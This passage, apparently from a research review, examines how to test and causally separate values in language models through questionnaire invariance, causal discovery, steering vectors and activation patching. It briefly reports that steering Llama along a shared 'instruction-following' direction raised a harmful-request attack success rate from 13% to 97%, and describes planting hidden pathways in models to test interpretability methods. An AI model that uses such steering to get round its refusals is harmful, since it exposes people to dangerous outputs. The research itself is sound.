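### Do human questionnaires work on models?

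Most invariance tests on model answers have compared models with people. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025, *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*) had GPT-4o-mini answer as about 300 British people in each of four studies and compared the results with real samples. Configural and metric invariance held consistently. Scalar invariance held only for the two scales that the researchers had developed from simulated answers, not for the two existing ones. On the existing scales, a difference between the simulated and human averages may therefore not reflect a difference in the trait.

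Contreras describes a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues in which three models took a Big Five questionnaire and agreed with both a statement and its opposite, shifting answers by up to 1.5 points. The answers lacked the factor structure found in humans, although they scored well on a common measure of consistency. He also cites evidence that models give more socially desirable answers, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they see more questions and apparently recognise a test. A steering vector that affected this recognition could change a score without changing the value behind it.

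Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones. They argue that human tests are calibrated on human populations and that their scores have no established meaning elsewhere. In their example, the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness among people but 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Open-mindedness therefore accounted for 36% of the variation in people's answers to it and about 6% of the variation in the model's.

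The human and model loadings are not quite comparable, because the human loading describes differences between people and the model's describes random variation between runs of one system. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 questions. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and report that versions with varied personas also failed.

Researchers also disagree about how strict a test should be. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, some consider full invariance too restrictive even for comparing countries, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that violations distort the conclusions. Human value surveys often fail the scalar step across populations, so a failure with language models does not prove that the models have no values.

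Someone steering a model is comparing the model with itself, so its scores don't need to mean what human scores mean. But the questions must still work the same way before and after steering, and Sühr and colleagues rightly point out that this invariance can fail between two versions of a model. Their paper also notes that, unlike psychologists studying people, a researcher studying a model can change it directly and see whether its scores respond as the theory predicts, and steering is one way to do this.

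### After a failed test

If the changes are not proportional to the loadings, the researcher can't interpret the total as a change in one value, though the value may still have moved. In the first example, regard for tradition rose by 0.5, and the answer to the third question rose by 0.70 more than that increase would produce. A failed test also doesn't identify the cause, which could be a badly worded question, a second factor, answers that reached the end of the scale, or a response bias. With thousands of prompts, the test will reject proportionality for deviations too small to matter, so the size of each deviation is more informative than the p-value.

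VanderWeele and Vansteelandt recommend looking at the questions in the Satisfaction with Life Scale one at a time rather than abandoning the scale, and the same approach is sensible after steering. If steering towards tradition changed only the answer to the question about following an elder's wishes in a ritual, it would be wrong to report a general rise in respect for authority. But for a couple deciding whether to follow their priest's wishes about a wedding, that one question could matter more than all the others.

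## Testing for a common cause, a direct effect or a side effect

Suppose the checks confirm that steering towards tradition raises the model's regard for authority. The remedy for the couple who want to keep their wedding rites without obeying the priest then depends on the cause. If regard for tradition itself raises regard for authority, a second vector can offset the effect. If the vector changes the persona behind both values, a vector that acts later in the computation might avoid the problem. If the vector merely picked up some deference from the texts used to make it, using balanced texts may be enough.

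### Factors and networks with the same correlations

Psychologists have faced a similar problem for a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the usual explanation is a single factor, general intelligence, that affects every score. The alternative that van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, defend is mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary helps with reasoning, for instance, and better reasoning helps with learning words. Each ability also has a limit K of its own, and these limits are uncorrelated across people. Growth stops when every ability reaches

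xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xᵢ is the level of ability i and Mᵢⱼ is the strength with which ability j supports it.

If all the interactions are equal, this model implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings. For example, if six values in a language model support one another, with each interaction at a strength of 0.1, and their limits vary equally, then every pair correlates at 0.39. A single factor with a loading of 0.62 on each value gives the same correlations, so no amount of data on these correlations could distinguish the two models.

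*What is the p-factor of psychopathology?* (van Bork, Epskamp and colleagues, 2017) uses lakes as an analogy. Clean water supports more kinds of life, and more life keeps the water clean, so measures of a lake's condition correlate positively across lakes. Factor analysis would extract a general factor of "lake health" from these measures, but biologists don't treat lake health as their cause. A general factor emerges mathematically whenever all the correlations are positive, so finding one adds no evidence for a common cause beyond the correlations themselves.

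Kruis and Maris (2016) prove in *Three representations of the Ising model* that, for yes-or-no answers, a third explanation can also give identical data. In this explanation, the variables are independent, but only some combinations get into the sample. Suppose tradition and authority are unrelated across everything people write, but a website promotes only texts that support both or oppose both. The two values will then correlate in a model's training text even though neither affects the other and nothing affects both.

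Correlations can rule out some explanations. If tradition affected authority only through conformity, the two would be uncorrelated among cases with the same level of conformity. If a single hidden factor influenced all three values, tradition and authority would still be somewhat correlated among those cases, because holding conformity constant doesn't hold the hidden factor constant (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016, *Network Psychometrics*). But observational data generally don't determine the causal structure, even when every effect is linear (Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues, 2026, *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*).

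### When two factors look like one

A causal effect can also hide the fact that there are two values at all. Let tradition and authority start out uncorrelated and equally variable, and let each keep 0.8 of its level at every step and take on 0.2 of the other's:

A(t) = 0.8 A(t−1) + 0.2 B(t−1)

B(t) = 0.2 A(t−1) + 0.8 B(t−1)

The sum of the two values never changes, but the gap between them shrinks by 40% at each step. Their correlation is 0.47 after one step, 0.77 after two and 0.99 after five. Someone who gave a questionnaire after the fifth step would find a single factor.

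VanderWeele and Batty (2020), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, prove that if at least one of two factors affects the other and the process stabilizes, a one-factor model will be enough to explain answers collected at a single time. In their example, factor analyses of a common questionnaire for anxiety and depression, including one that combined 28 samples, have led researchers to conclude that it measures only general distress. But long-term studies find that each condition makes the other more likely later. Two distinct conditions that cause each other could therefore have produced the same result.

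The proof requires random shocks to the factors to die away quickly. If new shocks of constant size keep arriving instead, and each factor in the example keeps only 0.6 of its level rather than 0.8, the correlation settles at 0.40 and the two factors remain easy to tell apart. VanderWeele and Batty argue that shocks to anxiety and depression may well fade by mid-life. Nobody knows whether shocks fade in a similar way in a language model. A model that has just written a paragraph in favour of the old rites might be more deferential in the next one, and a researcher who scored only the whole answer would not see which came first.

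VanderWeele and Batty also treat a two-factor result as evidence against a single factor, but VanderWeele's slides, *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, include a counterexample. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, one variable determined the answers to six questions, apart from noise. The answers to three questions changed mainly in the upper half of the variable's range, and the answers to the other three mainly in the lower half. The one-factor model was strongly rejected (p ≈ 10⁻³⁰⁶), and the two-factor model fitted well. Questions worded for and against a value can behave like this, so reversed questions, which help detect a tendency to agree with any statement, may also make one value look like two.

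Measuring the same people twice can help distinguish a direct effect from a common cause. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* covers 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism, the theory that abilities help each other grow, predicts this pattern, while a general factor does not. With a language model, a researcher can go further and change one of the values.

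### Steering each value in turn

If tradition affects authority but not the other way round, steering tradition should move both values and steering authority should move only authority. Other kinds of link give different results:

| How the values are linked | Change in authority per unit of tradition, steering tradition | Change in tradition per unit of authority, steering authority | Product |
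|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition affects authority | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Both vectors act only through a shared source | 0.6 | 1.67 | 1 |
| There is a shared source, but both vectors act after it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product in the last column is useful because it doesn't depend on the units of either scale. If two vectors work entirely through one shared source, they change the values in the same proportion, so the two ratios are reciprocals and their product is 1. If each value affects the other, the product must be below 1, since otherwise any small change would grow without limit. Multiplying the ratios is a proposed test, not an established one for language models, but the product can be calculated from any complete cross-effect matrix.

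The Big Five experiment shows roughly how this test would work. With perpendicular vectors in Llama, steering agreeableness changed it by 3.7 and neuroticism by −3.1, while steering neuroticism changed it by 3.2 and agreeableness by −3.1. Dividing the change in the other trait by the change in the steered trait gives ratios of −0.84 and −0.97. Their product is 0.81, which suggests that the two vectors act largely through something they share, despite being perpendicular. But many of the ratings were near the end of the scale, which pushes both ratios towards −1 and their product towards 1.

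In the made-up matrix for tradition, authority and kindness, the ratios were 0.6 and 0.17, for a product of 0.10, so the two vectors can't both be working only through a shared source. An effect of tradition on authority would explain the asymmetry, but so would a tradition vector made from deferential texts and an authority vector made from texts with little tradition in them. Asymmetry can therefore come from the vectors as well as from the values, and telling these causes apart requires more than one vector per value.

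### Several interventions on one value

Suppose a researcher raises tradition in three unrelated ways: with a vector from balanced texts, with a sparse-autoencoder feature and with a written instruction. Here are two possible sets of results for authority:

| Intervention | Change in tradition | Authority, first case | Ratio | Authority, second case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
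| Autoencoder feature | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Instruction | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.13 |

In the first case, authority rises by 0.6 for each unit of tradition however the researcher raises tradition, which is what we would expect if tradition affects authority. In the second case, the ratios differ, so the interventions must have side effects on authority that don't go through tradition. If effects are linear, at most one of the three can be free of side effects, because all interventions without them would give the same ratio. This test resembles the proportional-shift test but compares interventions instead of questions about one value.

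The reasoning comes from instrumental variables, a method for estimating the effect of one thing on another with the help of a third thing, the instrument, that changes the first. Geneticists use inherited gene variants as instruments and call this Mendelian randomization. *Investigating the effect of sexual behaviour on oropharyngeal cancer risk* lists the conditions. The instrument has to be reliably associated with the supposed cause, it must be independent of anything that confounds cause and outcome, and it must have no route to the outcome except through the supposed cause. If all three hold, the effect is

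effect of A on B = (change in B) / (change in A)

Steering meets two of these conditions more easily than genes do. The researcher can measure whether steering shifted tradition, and can compare steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts, which rules out confounding. The remaining condition, that the intervention affects authority only through tradition, is harder to establish. Hemani, Bowden and Davey Smith (2018), in *Evaluating the potential role of pleiotropy in Mendelian randomization studies*, call the corresponding assumption about genes unprovable. It is even more doubtful for steering vectors because, as Joshi and colleagues warn, a vector may exploit shortcuts instead of the model's natural computation. There appears to be no published instrumental-variable test of values in a language model, so using one here is also a proposal.

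Noise limits what we can learn from three interventions. If effects vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 400 prompts give each change in authority a standard error of 0.1. A test of whether the three ratios in the second case are equal then gives a χ² of about 25, far above the usual threshold of 6.0. With about 45 prompts, the standard error is 0.3 and χ² falls to 2.8, so chance could explain the differences. These figures treat the changes in tradition as exact, but in practice those have errors too, and an intervention that barely changes tradition gives a nearly useless ratio.

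### Why a constant ratio is not proof

Equal ratios can also come from a common cause. If the vector, the feature and the instruction all make the model write as a more conservative speaker, and such speakers show 0.6 units more regard for authority for each added unit of regard for tradition, all three ratios will be 0.6. Yet changing the model's regard for tradition alone would not change its regard for authority. Geneticists call this correlated pleiotropy. In the cancer example, a gene variant might influence both sexual behaviour and cancer through a general tolerance for risk. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mendelian randomization accounting for complex correlated horizontal pleiotropy*, add that the common cause could be a shared gene or a set of connected pathways.

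Several vectors can give the same result because they share a mistake. If someone makes five vectors from five samples of the same texts, and those texts mix tradition with deference in the same proportion, all five will have the same side effect. Using one vector at different strengths doesn't help either, as in the proportional-shift test. The interventions need to differ in ways that would give them different side effects.

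Steering authority helps to distinguish a shared source of authority and tradition from an effect of tradition on authority. If the authority vector acts through a shared source, it should raise tradition by 1.67 for each unit of authority. If tradition affects authority and not the reverse, tradition should not change. But tradition would also not change if the vector acted after the shared source, so a null result is weaker evidence than a ratio close to 1.67. *Mendelian randomization suggests a bidirectional, causal relationship between physical inactivity and adiposity* uses gene variants to examine a link in both directions, with a method that separates causal effects from shared ones.

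When researchers know the shared source and can measure it, *A Guide for Understanding and Designing Mendelian Randomization Studies* recommends including it as a second possible cause. For steering, that would mean fitting

ΔB = βΔA + γΔP

across many interventions, where P is how conservative the speaker seems, β is the effect of tradition and γ is the effect of the speaker. This works only if some interventions change A and P in different proportions. P is also hard to measure, because a judge who reads a defence of old wedding rites will probably guess that the speaker is conservative, and the estimate of P will then be partly a second estimate of tradition.

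*Mendelian randomization analysis for attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder* describes another approach, called CAUSE, which fits one model with a shared factor and no causal effect, fits another that also allows a causal effect, and checks which predicts the data better. CAUSE uses genetic variants from across the genome, and three interventions on tradition would be far too few for a similar comparison. If tradition affects authority, every intervention that raises tradition should also raise authority, including those that don't change the persona. With dozens of varied interventions, finding a few that raise tradition without changing authority would be strong evidence against a direct effect, provided that they had no side effects that lowered authority and could have hidden it.

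### A causal graph of 17 values

Kang and colleagues instead built their graph of values from a large table of answers to questions in ValueBench, a collection of questionnaires. This graph predicted steering effects better than the one based on Schwartz's theory. The researchers included the 17 values with more than 20 questions each, such as achievement, empathy and religiousness. They scored each answer as +1, 0 or −1 and averaged a model's answers to get its score on each value.

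To produce variation, they gave each of the two models 100 invented roles, plus an empty one, and combined every role with each of 25 sparse-autoencoder features, amplified a hundredfold. They chose the features most active on the words "your values" in the prompt. This gave 101 × 25 = 2,525 records per model, each with 17 scores. They set aside another 25 roles and 30% of the questions for testing.

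They then applied the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if its two variables are independent, either outright or when it holds some other variables constant. It then looks for patterns that reveal the direction of the remaining links. If A and B are each linked to C but are unrelated to each other until the algorithm holds C constant, both arrows must point to C. For example, grades and athletic ability can be negatively related among students admitted for either one, even if they are unrelated among applicants. The data leave many links without a direction, because A → C → B and A ← C ← B imply the same independences.

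The test was whether values downstream of a changed value changed more often than the rest. These are the full results for the inferred graph and for GPT-4o's graph:

| Model and method | Inferred graph: downstream | Inferred graph: others | Schwartz graph: downstream | Schwartz graph: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, autoencoder feature | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
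| Llama, role prompts | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, autoencoder feature | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The inferred graph did best on Llama with autoencoder steering, where the gap was 28 percentage points, compared with 6 on Gemma with the same method. Graphs that the two models generated themselves did about as badly as GPT-4o's, so a model's description of how its values are related is a poor predictor of how they change.

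The steering effects were fairly consistent. When a feature changed a model's answers on a value, about four in five of the changes went in the same direction. The test used new roles and new questions, so the graph must have captured something that carries over to new cases.

The relationships that carried over from the training records to the test may be only associations. Kang and colleagues did not change one value at a time. They counted any role or feature that altered a value as steering that value, whatever else it altered. If a stern, pious role changes both religiousness and empathy, the two will change together in the training records and again in the test, even if neither affects the other. To test whether religiousness affects empathy, someone would have to check whether interventions on religiousness change empathy more than interventions on empathy change religiousness.

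The scoring also sets no minimum size for a change, so a single different answer counts. Some values may change more easily than others, and a graph whose arrows mostly led to those values would score well even if it captured no causal relationships. Comparing the graph's predictions with predictions based only on each value's overall rate of change would show how much the arrows add. Kang and colleagues attribute the unexpected changes to steering that affects several values at once, and the missing ones to effects that cancel out or fade along the way. Both explanations are plausible, but they could be used to explain away the errors of almost any graph.

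### What the PC algorithm takes for granted

The PC algorithm assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones, so it cannot test for a hidden common cause. If a persona raises both tradition and authority, no other measured value will fully account for their correlation, and the algorithm will keep the link and treat it as an effect of one value on the other. The algorithm also assumes that there are no feedback loops, which rules out mutual reinforcement.

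The first assumption almost certainly fails in the data that Kang and colleagues used. They created the variation by changing the role and the feature, either of which can affect all 17 scores, but the graph includes only the scores and omits these causes. Records that share a role or a feature are also not independent, and treating them as independent makes weak associations look more certain than they are.

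Noisy scores also create false links. Suppose tradition affects authority only through conformity, with a correlation of 0.8 at each step. Holding conformity constant should remove the correlation between tradition and authority. But if 30% of the variation in the measured conformity score is noise, a correlation of 0.35 remains, and with 2,525 records the algorithm would certainly keep the link.

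The Fast Causal Inference algorithm, or FCI, allows for hidden common causes, so its answer is often less definite. An arrow from A to B means A affects B, possibly alongside a hidden common cause. A double-headed arrow means neither affects the other and something hidden affects both. A small circle at the end of a link means the data don't determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. Given only two correlated values, FCI puts a circle at both ends of the link. The standard version still assumes there are no feedback loops.

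To draw a double-headed arrow, the algorithm needs other variables that affect one value and not the other. Suppose X affects only tradition and Y affects only authority. If X is unrelated to authority, tradition can't be affecting authority, because X would then be related to authority too. If Y is also unrelated to tradition, authority isn't affecting tradition. If the two values still correlate, the remaining explanation is a hidden common cause. Steering each value in turn relies on the same reasoning, with the two vectors in place of X and Y.

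The 17 values all respond to the same roles, so variables like X and Y may be rare among them. But the roles and features could serve the same purpose if the analysis included them as variables that no value can affect. Each role consists of a name, a gender, a job and a personality type, some of which may influence only a few values. Kang and colleagues already recorded this information, so someone could try this without running either model again.

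## Tracing the path from a steered value to another value

Suppose steering a model towards tradition raises the weight it gives to authority by 0.50. Causal mediation analysis divides this effect into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, or mediator, and the part that doesn't. In a language model, a mediator can be any component whose activations a researcher can store and replace. If one component accounts for most of the rise in authority but little of the rise in tradition, holding its activations at their unsteered level might let researchers steer the model towards tradition without giving authority much more weight.

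### Direct and indirect effects

Write Y(s, m) for the weight the model gives to authority when steering is s (1 for on, 0 for off) and the component is in state m. Let M(1) be the state the component takes when steering is on, and M(0) its state when steering is off. Judea Pearl's definitions from 2001 are then

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

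natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Four runs on the same prompt give all the numbers:

| Steering | State of the component | Rise in authority |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Unsteered | 0 |
| On | Steered | 0.50 |
| On | Unsteered | 0.10 |
| Off | Steered | 0.30 |

The total effect is 0.50 and the direct effect is 0.10. The other 0.40 disappears when the researcher holds the component at its unsteered state, so 0.40 passes through that component while steering is on. Pearl's natural indirect effect is only 0.30, because the remaining 0.10, called the interaction, occurs only when steering is on *and* the component is in its steered state.

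Papers use the term "natural indirect effect" for different quantities. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use it for the 0.40 and call the 0.30 the pure indirect effect, while *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) follows Pearl, who uses it for the 0.30. Someone who plans to block the component needs the 0.40, because they will block it while steering is on.

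In a study of people, nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)). If a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure, measuring its direct effect would require patients who take the drug but have the blood pressure they would have had without it. Researchers have to estimate those patients' outcomes from other patients. *Estimation and Inference on Nonlinear and Heterogeneous Effects* (2017) explains that in a linear model, the mediated effect is the drug's effect on blood pressure times the effect of blood pressure on heart attacks. This calculation is correct only if nothing unmeasured, such as diet, affects both blood pressure and heart attacks.

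A researcher can run the prompt without steering, store a component's activations, then run the same prompt with steering and replace that component's activations with the stored ones. Vig and colleagues used this technique, called activation patching, in 2020 to trace gender bias through attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens.

Patching is simplest when the model gives a single answer, such as a rating from 0 to 10. When it writes a page of advice, the steered and unsteered texts soon contain different words, so the stored activations no longer match. The researcher can instead run the unsteered model on the text the steered model has written so far and copy activations from that run.

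### Finding the component

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and a researcher could also test whole layers, or subspaces made up of a few directions within an activation. Patching each candidate and ranking them by how much the other value changes takes longer than choosing the heads that best detect authority, but it measures each candidate's effect directly. How well a head detects authority may not predict that effect. *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of reasoning, found no consistent advantage in steering the heads that best separated its examples over steering random ones.

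Each patch requires a measurement of both values, because a component may carry the target effect too:

| Component held at its unsteered state | Rise in tradition | Rise in authority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Some heads in layer 20 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Some heads in layer 12 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Resetting the layer-12 heads removes 70% of both the unwanted effect and the wanted one. Steering less strongly would do the same, so only the layer-20 heads are worth blocking.

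The researcher then repeats the test on new prompts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) found that components look more specific than they are when researchers test them on the examples used to select them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching in unrelated states as a control, since a patch may have an effect only because it disturbs the model.

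Researchers have already traced the effects of steering vectors in roughly this way. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied vectors trained to improve reasoning, leaving one component unsteered at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added near the end of the network largely bypassed attention, acting partly on the output probabilities directly and partly through the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, some of the effect went through attention, but no single head accounted for it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that vectors for refusing requests keep most of their effect when the researcher freezes which tokens each head attends to. A search limited to attention heads could therefore miss much of the path from tradition to authority.

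### Swapping one value and sparing the other

Causal abstraction tests a more detailed hypothesis, that the model's computation matches a simple program with named variables. The model's wedding ratings in the earlier table fit a program that starts at 2, adds 4 if the rites are old, and adds 3 if the priest approves. Here the hypothesis is that one subspace of the activation holds the number for tradition and another holds the number for authority.

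An interchange intervention tests this by copying one subspace from one prompt into another. For example, a prompt with recent rites and a disapproving priest scored 2, and a prompt with old rites and an approving priest scored 9. The intervention copies the tradition subspace from the second prompt into the first. If the subspace holds only tradition, the new score should be 6. A score of 9 would mean that the swap also copied the priest's approval, and a score of 5 would mean that the subspace holds authority instead of tradition. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the program's answer.

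Researchers often use distributed alignment search to find the subspaces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as freezing the model's weights and learning a change of coordinates that makes as many swaps as possible produce the expected output.

RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests whether an intervention changes one attribute of something without changing the others. For example, a researcher might try to make a model place Paris in Japan while still placing it in Europe. Country and continent are at least as closely linked as tradition and authority, so RAVEL is a good template for a test of values.

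*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for finding the components behind a behaviour and the variables inside activations. For finding variables, methods that learn from labels did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than the activation's ordinary coordinates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods in a later competition on the same benchmark. Those gains need careful interpretation because Sutter and colleagues have shown that a flexible enough nonlinear map can match any program to any network, so a high score could come from the map rather than the model.

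### When patching misleads

Patching one component at a time can miss a path that has a backup. Suppose two heads can each pass on the full rise in authority. Resetting either one leaves the rise at 0.50, so both look irrelevant, but resetting both reduces it to 0.10. The researcher can detect this with all four combinations:

contrast = Y(neither reset) − Y(first reset) − Y(second reset) + Y(both reset)

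In this example, the contrast is 0.50 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.10 = −0.40. It would be zero if the two heads' effects simply added up. (Mueller and colleagues found that the effects of steering two features add almost exactly, but the components that pass on a single push can still interact.)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found large interactions between attention heads in GPT-2 small, on a task in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name Mary. They scored how strongly the model preferred the right name. Restoring one important head in a run on a prompt with different names raised the score by 2.58, but disabling that head in a normal run lowered it by only 0.29. Another head's contribution rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they disabled the main heads that copy the name. Disabling all 144 heads lowered the score by 3.68, while disabling only the 26 in the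 known circuit lowered it by 4.75, because without those 26, the remaining heads favoured the wrong name.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, applied the four-way contrast to pairs of heads in the same circuit and found much less interaction. Changing an earlier head altered the effect of a later one by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run, although the largest deviation in the median run was 17%. The two results are compatible because Kadu and colleagues tested two heads at a time and fixed the later head's output, so the earlier head could not change what the later one wrote. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each head interacts with everything else that a change of prompt affects.

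They also prove that the interaction is at most the product of the change in the component, the change in everything that bypasses it, and a measure of how curved the later computation is. This explains why Vig and colleagues, who only swapped a pronoun, could reasonably assume there was no interaction. Strong steering makes a much larger change. Doubling its strength roughly doubles both changes, so the interaction could quadruple while the ordinary effects only double. Tracing a path at the strength one intends to use is therefore safest.

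The model may also reach the same answer another way. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), setting three attention heads to zero reduced Gemma-4-26B's accuracy on a visual matching task to chance when it answered directly, but accuracy returned to 100% when it wrote out its reasoning first. A block that works on one-word ratings of the wedding rites might fail when the model reasons about the priest before giving advice.

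Patching can also create activations that the model never produces by itself. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including patching with a difference of averages, move activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these changes are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others trigger computations that the model doesn't normally use.

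Subspace patches are especially prone to this, as Makelov and colleagues showed. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for deferential prompts and −1 for others, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would raise authority if it changed. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction, (1, 1) rescaled to length one, from a deferential prompt at (1, 0) into another prompt at (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1). Authority rises, and the researcher concludes that the diagonal direction carries deference, but authority rose only because the patch changed the second coordinate, which is 0 on every unpatched prompt.

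Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. To study the question, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to unnatural activations. Liu and Chen then used distributed alignment search to find a direction controlling whether the model writes "he" or "she". For the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on a planted pathway. The patched activations in these false successes were, if anything, closer to natural ones than those in genuine successes, so measuring that distance didn't help to identify them.

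Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception came when they barred the search from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on such neurons. But their check missed nearly all planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, so the low figures are weak evidence that pathways of this kind are rare.

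An unnatural route may be acceptable to someone who only wants to hold authority down while steering tradition, as long as it works on new prompts. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain why the model normally links the two values.

### Heads that carry several values

The most direct search for values in attention heads is by Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*. They studied honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness, along with three qualities of style, in six models. For each value, they trained a probe on every head, picked the 15% of heads with the most accurate probes, and reduced those heads' outputs to a thousandth. Another language model then judged the answers. These are the shares of answers in Llama-3.1-8B that had the quality in question:

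| Quality | No heads masked | Random heads masked | Selected heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones for honesty and helpfulness, but masking them may have damaged the model more generally, and incoherent answers are also unhelpful. To rule this out, Ma and colleagues measured how well the masked models predicted ordinary text, and they report the same score to two decimal places in every condition. This is hard to believe, because masking even random heads lowered honesty by 20 points. The masks may not have been active in the text-prediction test.

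Many of the heads were selected for more than one value. Of the roughly 154 heads selected for each value in Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness and honesty share 95, honesty and helpfulness 89, and harmlessness and helpfulness 86. Two sets of that size chosen independently at random would share about 23. Masking the heads for any of these three values also affected the other two. The paper's mathematical argument for combining values assumes that values share few heads, and these counts contradict that assumption.

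Two values that share a head may still be separable, because a head's output in this model has 128 numbers and can hold several directions. In the shared heads, the directions for harmlessness and honesty were on average 94 degrees apart, and those for harmlessness and helpfulness were 64 degrees apart. Resetting one direction within a head might therefore spare a value that masking the whole head would damage. As with any two value directions, though, a right angle doesn't guarantee that changing one will leave the other value unaffected.

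Liga and colleagues give a reason for caution in interpreting shared heads. In 14 models, they selected the ten heads that most affected moral verdicts, then tested them on pairs of phrases that differed in morality or in some other standard, such as prudence or good manners. Five people had rated the phrases to confirm which standard was involved. The heads accounted for the same share of the effect on both kinds of pair when the prompt contained the word "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and nearly the same share without it (0.90). Removing them weakened moral and other verdicts equally, by a fifth to a quarter.

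So these heads seem to be part of a general mechanism for judging things good or bad. If tradition and authority share heads, the reason could be that the model uses both in these judgments. The models also represented which standard applied, though this had less influence. Removing the direction for morality weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11% in seven of eight models, and affected other preferences less or not at all. Directions specific to one standard are more useful than the shared heads for separating two values.

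### Two routes to the same value

A single value can also have more than one route. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared values that a model expresses unprompted with values it expresses because an instruction tells it to. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they made an intrinsic vector from answers without any such instruction and a prompted vector from answers with one. They then subtracted from each vector the part that lay along the other and steered with what remained. The table gives the average rise in Qwen2.5-7B's score on the steered value, across five languages:

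| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted part | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic part | 1.62 | 0.52 |

Both remainders still raised the value. On the questionnaire, the prompted vector's remainder kept 73% of the full vector's effect and the intrinsic vector's remainder kept 27%, but in free answers each kept about half. The two vectors therefore raise the same value in partly different ways, though their effects may still pass through the same later layers.

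Part of what the prompted vectors add is not specific to any value. The differences between prompted and intrinsic vectors pointed in similar directions for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. When Han and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along the average difference while a system prompt encouraged it to answer harmful requests, the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 13% to 97%. The common part therefore seems to make a model follow instructions.

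A vector made by telling the model to value tradition may also make the model more obedient, which is a problem for someone who wants to steer towards tradition without deference. Obeying a user is different from advising a couple to obey their priest, but the cross-effect matrix would show whether the two change together. An intrinsic vector may affect authority through a different path, so a block that works for one vector needs to be tested separately on the other.

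### What a path allows

If holding the layer-20 heads at their unsteered state keeps the rise in tradition at 0.95 and cuts the rise in authority to 0.10, a developer can keep holding them there whenever the model is steered. Authority then stays close to its unsteered level, but the model also has to run without steering to supply the heads' states, which roughly doubles the computation. Setting the heads to a fixed average takes less computation, but they would then no longer respond to details about the priest in the prompt.

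A successful block doesn't identify why the two values were linked. Several explanations predict the same result:

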